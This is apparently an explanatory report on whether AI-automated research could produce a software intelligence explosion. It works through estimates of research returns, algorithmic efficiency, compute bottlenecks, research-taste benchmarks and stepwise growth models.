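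Whether broad ability also accelerates depends on how much each doubling of efficiency raises it. In the first worked case, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling raises broad ability by 10 per cent, the second by 5 per cent and the third by 2.5 per cent. Research is speeding up, but broad progress is slowing down, because the gain halves with each doubling while the time falls by only 13 per cent. Broad ability would accelerate only if the percentage gain shrank by less than 13 per cent from one doubling to the next.

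There are good reasons to expect some gap. Developers can train AI intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which include much of programming, mathematics and algorithm tuning. Business strategies and judgements about patients are much harder to grade automatically, and suitable training data may be scarce. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that, with current designs and training methods, even unlimited effective compute would leave AI weak in such areas.

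Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. AI could solve long-standing problems in mathematics and computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remained slow. Those fields could also catch up suddenly. A system built only to improve benchmark scores might discover how AI can learn new skills from very few examples, or keep learning while in use, and other systems could then apply that discovery to the work AI had been worst at.

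## Estimates of the return to AI research

Researchers have tried to estimate *r* using data from the years when people did nearly all AI research, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples in a year while effort doubles, efficiency doubles 1.58 times for one doubling of effort, so *r* is 1.58 (ln 3 / ln 2).

The ratio is exact only while efficiency grows at a constant rate. It is too high if progress is slowing, because part of the recent pace is temporary, and too low if progress is speeding up.

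The error can be large. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) examined the chess program Stockfish, whose efficiency grew 55 per cent a year between 2013 and 2024, while the number of tests its developers ran each day grew 23 per cent a year, a ratio of 2.4. But fitting Jones's full equation to both records gave an *r* of 0.83. The fitted values, 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, imply that the growth rate of efficiency was falling by about 17 per cent a year.

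Fitting the full equation works only if effort and output sometimes move separately. In the American economy they rose so closely together that Erdil and colleagues got about as much information about λ and β from 66 years of data as they would have from three independent observations. They could not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. AI data have a similar weakness because staff, compute and efficiency have all been growing at once.

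### How fast algorithms have improved

The best-known estimate for language models is a threefold gain in efficiency each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derived it from models released between 2012 and 2023, and considered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study for a range of two- to sixfold, but most newer estimates are higher.

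The sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues rests on three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, Meta used the same methods with different amounts of compute, so the differences in capability come from compute alone. On average, multiplying compute by 2.7 (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale) added 0.168 to a model's capability score. The best models' scores rose about 0.297 a year more than their extra compute could explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so a year of better software raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

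The 0.168 is the weak point because it comes from only twelve models. Used alone, the first LLaMA family would give a yearly gain of fivefold, the second fourfold, and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold. The LLaMA 3.1 figure is higher because extra compute helped those models less, so more compute would be needed to match a given improvement in software.

Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, suggested a figure of about tenfold in a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI. The figure also covers post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or teach it to reason step by step. Early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the compute to reach the same results on some benchmarks, but companies publish too little about post-training for anyone to establish a trend. Ho admits that his estimate could change from day to day.

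The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, published much higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each level, it draws a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The required compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average.

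| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Best models, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, for the next year) |

Catching up is easier than leading, partly because developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3 per cent of its training compute. But DistilBERT could not have been trained this way before BERT existed, and the 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT. Catch-up rates are therefore a poor guide to how fast research advances the frontier. They can also be very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute.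 If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 244 million.

The threefold estimate assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. If those with the most compute also have the best methods, the calculation counts gains from software as gains from compute, and the estimate is too low. If developers with less compute make up for it with better methods, the estimate is too high. The economist Parker Whitfill raised this objection, which Ho calls potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". All the estimates could also be too high if developers have tuned their models to do well on benchmarks.

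Ho also doubts that new algorithms account for most of the gain. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs aren't that different. Better training data probably explains much of the gap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some algorithmic gains grow with the amount of compute.

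These figures are all for training, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a study that estimated an efficiency gain of about threefold a year from the falling price of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Forethought assumes that efficiency doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, for both training and running models. An estimate of the workforce's size is therefore easier to defend if it assumes a threefold or fourfold annual gain rather than a tenfold one.

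### How fast research effort has grown

Some researchers measure effort by counting the people or papers in a whole field, while others add up the inputs a single company uses. A narrow count of a new field starts from almost nothing and grows quickly, which makes *r* look low.

A company's research effort combines several inputs. If it spends its budget efficiently, the growth rate of its effort is the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by each one's share of spending:

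*g*_R = *S*_L *g*_L + *S*_E *g*_E + *S*_K *g*_K

Here *L* is research staff, *E* is experimental compute and *K* is the compute used to run AI systems as researchers. Each *S* is a share of spending and each *g* is a growth rate.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied this approach to OpenAI after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. They left out AI researchers, which then did little of the work. OpenAI's compute spending grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year (3.7-fold) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). In 2024 the company budgeted about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute made up 59 per cent of the total. A fuller count, which includes shares given to staff, puts it at about 75 per cent. Using the midpoint of 67 per cent, research effort grew at

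0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

or about 3.2-fold a year. If efficiency tripled each year, a continuous rate of 1.1, *r* was about 0.96. With a sixfold gain it would be 1.6, and with a tenfold gain 2.0. The disagreement about algorithms is thus enough to move *r* from just below the threshold to twice the threshold. OpenAI's spending also understates the growth of its compute, because computing gets cheaper every year, so the true *r* was probably somewhat lower in each case.

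AI labour makes the return to research harder to estimate for recent years. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Dividing a recent efficiency gain by the growth of research effort in 2024 could therefore overestimate *r* considerably, because the 2024 figure leaves out this later growth in AI labour.

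### Values of *r* for AI and other software

For four kinds of software besides chess, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a yearly count of people publishing on each. They combined these with a deliberately vague starting assumption that *r* had a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.

| Software | Simple ratio | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
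| Chess (Stockfish) | 2.4 | 0.8 | about 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error, and the estimate for them is of how little experience they need rather than how little compute.

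The ranges don't account for uncertainty about the data. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues relied on a paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and converted this into a doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law. The central estimates of λ for all the software except chess are also above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Chess has by far the best data, and it is the only case where the central estimate of *r* is below 1.

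Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using counts of papers. All three central estimates are above 1, and the one for language models is the highest. The uncertainty is again large, however, and taken together the estimates include values above and below the threshold.

Forethought gives a higher range, about 1 to 4. It starts from the estimate for computer vision and a rough comparison for algorithms in general. Their median efficiency gain was 28 per cent a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew about 7 per cent a year, which gives an *r* of roughly 4. Forethought then allows that post-training and faster-running models could as much as double *r*, and that new capabilities might double it again.

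These allowances are judgements rather than measurements, and they overlap with newer estimates of efficiency. Ho's tenfold gain already includes post-training, so adding Forethought's allowance for post-training to it would count the same progress twice.

All these values describe research done with growing computing power. For an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2. Ho and Whitfill consider dividing their estimates by three, since compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort in their figures for OpenAI. That would put all their estimates below 1.

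### Why Ho and Whitfill want experiments

Ho and Whitfill are sceptical of their own numbers. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. For example, the residual connections in today's language models, which carry information past some of a network's layers, were heavily inspired by work on computer vision. Figures from OpenAI alone also miss academic research. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise *r*.

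They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up progress. They worry more about Jones's equation, which economists developed for economies where research effort grows a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, effort could grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has tested the equation under such conditions.

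Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Further experiments could vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much progress comes from each. Others could test whether discoveries made in small training runs still work in large ones. The largest of these tests would need as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

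Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper options. A company could run the experiment with AI systems in place of human researchers, or ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Managers' guesses would be much weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but they would concern the same company, period and kind of research.

### The 15 per cent threshold

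Cunningham and colleagues derive their threshold of 15 per cent more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by multiplying three numbers. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

- The return to research, *r*. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so *r* is ln 3 divided by ln 3, or 1.
- The effect of efficiency on capability. They take this from the effect of extra training compute, which is 4.5 ECI points per doubling, or 6.5 for a 2.7-fold increase.
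- The effect of capability on research effort, which nobody has measured well. Call it ε (epsilon), the proportional rise in effort for each ECI point.

The condition 1 × 6.5 × ε > 1 holds only if ε is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so under these assumptions, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15 per cent more productive to meet the condition.

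Their estimate of the actual gain, 9 per cent per point, comes from spreading the engineers' reported fourfold gain over 16 points (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). The 16 points are the gap between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. The calculation assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of that release. At 9 per cent per point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. Engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive, rather than four, for the product to reach 1.

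This result is sensitive to the estimate of how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency improved sixfold a year while effort tripled, *r* would be 1.6 and the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent, the same as the estimated gain. With a tenfold improvement, the threshold would be about 7 per cent, and AI progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration. But effort may also have more than tripled, now that companies run so many coding agents. If effort and efficiency both grew sixfold, *r* would be 1 again and the threshold would return to 15 per cent.

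An error in the 6.5 figure may matter less. If extra compute raises scores by less than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold would be higher. But each point gained through better software would then be worth more compute, so an efficiency estimate based on the same scores would also rise. That would raise *r* and cancel the error in the threshold.

The 9 per cent figure depends on which measure of productivity is used as a proxy for research effort. Besides the fourfold figure, Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The table spreads each gain over the same 16 points, although the surveys and code counts cover different people and periods.

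| Reported gain | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2% |
| 2× | 4% |
| 4× | 9% |
| 8× | 14% |

Even the eightfold figure implies slightly less than 15 per cent per point, and lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. A fourfold gain in engineers' productivity also speeds up research by less than fourfold, because experiments still need compute. If labour makes up a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, making it four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

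The 9 per cent estimate could be too low, depending on when the gain came. If the whole fourfold improvement came with the last eight points, each of those points added 19 per cent, well above the threshold. Repeated measurements with each new model could show when the gain came, which self-reports collected at a single moment can't.

Research budgets provide a check that doesn't rely on surveys. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older work on the trade-off between training and running models that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by AI researchers' share of research spending. Even at 30 per cent, AI researchers would have to account for about half of spending for one point to add 15 per cent to total effort. No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think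 it is probably still low. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for coding models rose 100-fold in six months, so it must have been 1 per cent or less beforehand. Growth that fast could soon make any estimate based on past budgets obsolete.

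## Whether fixed computing power would stop the acceleration

In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms would supply more AI researchers but no more chips. Sceptics object that research takes experiments as well as thinking. A thousand times as many researchers could propose more ideas and waste fewer experiments. But once the experiments were about as well designed as they could be, additional researchers would just be waiting for results. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each gain would take more experiments on the same chips.

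### How much thinking alone could speed up research

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, states this objection in its strongest form before arguing against it. It uses an equation that economists call the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

*R* = [α *E*^ρ + (1−α) *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*R* is research effort, *E* is experimental compute, *L* is the amount of thinking that people or AI systems do, and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is above 0, the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make research arbitrarily fast. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and fixed compute caps research effort.

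Suppose *E* and *L* both start at 1 with equal weights, and ρ is −0.2. As *L* grows without limit while *E* stays fixed, *L*^−0.2 shrinks to zero. That leaves 0.5^(−5) = 32, so research can become at most 32 times as fast.

| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
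| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling somewhere between 2 and 100. Epoch AI has argued against a software explosion using an estimate of about −0.4 for American factories, which gives a ceiling below 6. The ceiling also depends on the weights. At a ρ of −0.2, it falls from 32 to 7.6 if compute has two-thirds of the weight, which is roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending in 2024.

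If research effort has a ceiling, acceleration cannot last. Once effort levels off, growth slows under Jones's equation for any β above 0. Ho and Whitfill point out that this happens whatever the value of *r*.

Progress can still accelerate before reaching the ceiling, but perhaps not by much. As thinking becomes abundant, its share of research effort falls, and growth stops accelerating once that share drops below 1/*r*. If *r* is 3, λ is 1, the weights are equal and ρ is −0.2, progress accelerates until thinking has grown 32-fold, and by then the growth rate is only a third higher than at the start. If ρ is −0.1 instead, progress accelerates until thinking has grown about a thousandfold, and the growth rate peaks at about three-quarters above its starting level. These figures exclude the one-time jump when a large AI workforce first starts work.

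### Evidence from AI companies' spending

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the parameter ρ for AI research. It uses data on staff numbers, pay, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. It reports its results as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

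Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily use experiments in place of thinking will buy far more than ten times as much compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will buy hardly any more. If companies keep their costs as low as possible,

ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ ln(pay / price of compute)

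In this first version σ was 2.58, so a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute went with a roughly 380-fold rise in compute per employee. On this estimate, compute and thinking are strong substitutes, with ρ of about 0.6.

In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Training runs have grown so fast that such an experiment has become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though computing has become cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments, as they would if nothing could replace them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

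| Data and method | σ for compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1. Taken literally, it gives a ρ of −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 300. It is close enough to 1 that the inputs could still be substitutes, but the first version is less secure than it appears from the 2.58 alone.

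The second version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year, as a press report said OpenAI did in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so companies were almost bound to look unresponsive to the price of those experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. They also argue that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ. But they had calculated research compute from training compute, so adding it was very likely to change the result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

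### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

The two versions make different assumptions about what counts as a useful experiment. Suppose a test on a small model of fixed ability can show whether an idea works. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many tests and twice as many AI researchers. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever ρ is, so growth accelerates if *r* is above 1, as it would without any compute bottleneck.

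Suppose a useful test needs 1 per cent as much compute as the company's largest training run. If the company splits its computing power equally between that run and experiments, it has enough for 100 tests. Doubling efficiency makes the largest model better, but each test still needs 1 per cent as much compute as that run, so the company can still do only 100.

Forethought doubts that experiments have to be this large, because researchers may learn to predict the results of large runs from ever smaller ones. It adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

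A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* replied that this may not be true inside a leading company. Whether a model costs $1 million or $100 million, its developer can spend an extra 50% on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size. Davidson thought companies had expanded their largest runs faster than their total compute, but he wasn't confident about it.

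Another commenter argued from history against low values of ρ. Since 2012 the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold, while the labour devoted to leading AI research has grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If ρ were −0.4 and the two inputs mattered equally today, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 2 per cent. A low ρ also implies that companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, but they have not. Davidson accepted this as evidence that ρ for compute is above −0.2. It is much weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed far less.

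Factories may also be a poor guide to AI research. Economists typically estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. AI researchers can also test an idea on a model a thousandth of full size, which a washing-machine factory has no equivalent way of doing.

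Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms find new methods that suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. But they would still have to find out which new methods work, and that could also require experiments.

He also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves, since they would mean that even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could not speed up AI progress tenfold. The commenter who raised the historical point supported this with a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's resources, but whose employees think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. If that company would progress ten times more slowly, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better staff ran out at exactly today's level.

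A sceptic can answer that such a company would have more compute than it could use, while real researchers constantly ask for more. This suggests that compute limits today's researchers more than it would limit the slower ones, but it doesn't establish a ceiling as low as ten. Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

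### How much compute better judgement saves

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much good judgement can improve the results from a fixed amount of experimental compute. It set eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, for up to 40 hours of computing. The study compared each model's attempts with the best attempt at each problem by 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent.

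If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.4). The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

In the production function, better judgement has the same effect as extra experimental compute, and it raises the ceiling in the same proportion. A multiplier of 2.3 would raise a ceiling of 32 to 74. If the multiplier kept doubling, the effective compute from a fixed stock of chips would keep doubling too.

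But most of the improvement so far has come from catching up with human experts. The multiplier rose about 85-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5, and only the last factor of 2.3 was beyond the experts' level. Models have become much quicker at reaching a good answer, but the quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

Progress on these problems was also easier to measure than progress in most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This comparison is unfair to the model, since the experts could see their scores, and with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained an invented component, but none of the experts' did either.

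The test also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the preferences of experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Other people would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

A researcher who could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90 per cent of that gap by late 2030.

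It is less clear how much extra thinking helps a given model. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost rose by half, but the improvement could have been due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per attempt.

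Jaffe and Sherburn also add their result to the earlier calculation, which left out experimental judgement and gave a threshold of 15 per cent more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their tasks, one extra point is worth about 15 per cent more experimental compute. In a company with fully automated research, progress would then sustain its own acceleration if one point were also worth at least 21 per cent more AI researchers. That threshold is within the range of 15 to 30 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues give.

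But if a third of research spending still goes to human staff, only the upper half of that range is enough, and no value in it is enough once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. By this calculation, a company that divided its research budget as OpenAI did in 2024 could not sustain an acceleration. Both results assume that the savings models achieve on a single chip also apply to research on the largest systems.

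### Algorithms that need larger computers

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of the largest training run. That could slow progress even if experiments required no computing power, because some algorithms are much better than older ones only when developers use them to train large models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent innovations from a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. All the innovations they tested, together with the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale.

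Switching from LSTMs to transformers saves more compute at larger scales. In a second set of experiments, transformers needed about an eighth as much compute as LSTMs to reach an easy target and a 29th as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the amounts of training compute used in 2023 gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data, multiplies the gain by 3.7. These two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of a total gain of 3,360-fold. With very little compute, the total gain might be only 20-fold over the same period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

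The large figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to training budgets thousands of times larger, so a small error in the slope would change them a lot. The group didn't test improvements in training data, which may explain part of the 22,000 that is still unaccounted for.

If these results are roughly right, the usual estimates of *r* are too high for a world with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the MIT findings as efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year for leading models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If research effort triples each year, these figures give an *r* of 0.83 for leading models and 0.37 for small ones. Both estimates exclude gains from post-training.

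They can also make an algorithm appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose a company keeps using the same modern transformer and only increases its training compute. The algorithm appears to become about 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but it shows no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer.

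Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme toy model. Forecasters usually assume that capability *C* is algorithmic efficiency *A* multiplied by training compute *T*. In the toy model,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

so efficiency counts only up to the level of the available compute. Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, whereas the usual assumption would put capability at 100,000. As long as *T* has always been larger than *A*, the two equations give exactly the same history. A forecaster with only that history would have no warning that progress was about to stop.

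Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why the historical pattern might not hold. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they knew they would soon have larger computers. They had little reason to keep looking for better ways to use a fixed amount of compute, although academic groups with small budgets already do some of this. An AI system that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would have a strong incentive to look for such methods.

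With fixed computing power, finding improvements that work at full scale would depend partly on how well small experiments reveal them. Of the two large changes in the MIT study, a small test would have identified one, the transformer, because it was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM on the easy target. The other, Chinchilla scaling, replaced an earlier rule that recommended too little training data for large models. Researchers had got that rule wrong partly because they derived it from models that were too small.

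## Research cycles that take time and work that cannot be split

More chips let a company do more things at once, but they don't always let it finish one thing sooner. If ten experiments each take three days and each depends on the result of the one before, the series takes thirty days, however many chips or AI researchers the company has. A new model also takes time to train, and it can't help with research until that training is finished.

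Jones's equation leaves out this delay. In the equation, gains compound continuously, so an improvement found in the morning already speeds up research that afternoon.

### Growth that comes in steps

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University argues that modelling AI progress with continuous equations makes singular growth look much easier than it is. AI improves in steps, as each system helps to build a better one that then takes over the work. The time each step takes is called the generation time. Continuous equations are good enough when the steps are very short. For example, if a microphone picks up its own sound from a speaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of a tenth of a second, which listeners often don't notice. But steps in AI research can last months or years.

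Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th cycle and Δ*A*ₙ the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if

Σ *T*ₙ is finite and Σ Δ*A*ₙ is infinite.

The first condition means that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, and the second means that their gains add up without limit. Meeting one by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. In the table, capability starts at 1 and the first cycle takes a year.

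| Cycle length | Gain per cycle | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one year | Current level squared | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3.3 million |
| Halves every time | Always 1 | 2 | infinite | – | – | – |
| Halves until it reaches one month | Equal to current level | 2 | 32 | 131,072 | 537 million | 2.2 trillion |

With cycles of a fixed length, growth is extremely fast, but *A* never reaches infinity in a finite time. The continuous version of the first row, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², would reach infinity after one year, by which time the stepwise version would have reached only 2.

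The second row is singular although its gains never get larger. It is also physically absurd. With less than a day left in year two, capability is still only 11, and the fiftieth cycle would have to last about 56 nanoseconds.

In the third row, growth accelerates while the cycles get shorter. Once the cycles reach the one-month floor, growth becomes exponential again, but with twelve doublings a year instead of one.

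Growth isn't necessarily singular just because research cycles shrink towards zero. If the cycles take a year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, about 12,000 of them fit into the first decade, but their total length has no limit, so growth can't be singular. If they shrink slightly faster, with the *n*th cycle taking 1/*n*^1.01 years, infinitely many fit into about a hundred years. A process can be singular and still be far slower, over any period of practical interest, than one that isn't.

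A fixed delay prevents singular growth even when a large company has many projects under way and improvements arrive almost continuously. Ord considers a continuous equation in which today's progress depends on capability some fixed time ago. Under this equation, growth can accelerate, but capability never reaches infinity by a finite date.

### How long a cycle takes

Ord gives a wide range of cycle lengths. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the most advanced chips, takes decades, while designing a better pretraining process takes months. Improving an agent's scaffold, the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools, can take seconds. But the shortest cycles change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that kept rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying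 model stayed the same.

Chan and colleagues think the most important slow step is the training run, which can take three months or more. They say there is no direct evidence of how much training runs would hold progress back. Using the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates and assuming no other bottlenecks, they calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. By then, efficiency would double in about two weeks, so the methods behind a three-month training run would be badly out of date before it finished.

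A company could avoid retraining from scratch by repeatedly improving an existing model after pretraining. It could also use more efficient algorithms to shorten training, rather than to train a more capable model in the same time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much shortening training would delay the acceleration of software research. On its central assumptions, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. Halving the training time as well takes a sixth doubling, which the company uses to train an equally capable model with half the computation, so acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

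The delay is much larger in Forethought's simulation, which starts when AI fully automates research, with training runs taking 100 days and software improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Simulated software progress becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. Starting with 30-day training runs shortens the 16 months to about 10. The simpler calculation gives a smaller delay because it assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs as research sped up. Retraining would therefore cause the longest delay if full automation came suddenly.

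Both calculations rely on the assumption that the delay can shrink without limit, which Ord doubts. Using efficiency gains to cut a 100-day run to one hour would take a 2,400-fold gain, none of which would make the model more capable. The calculations are more believable for the first few doublings than for the approach to infinity.

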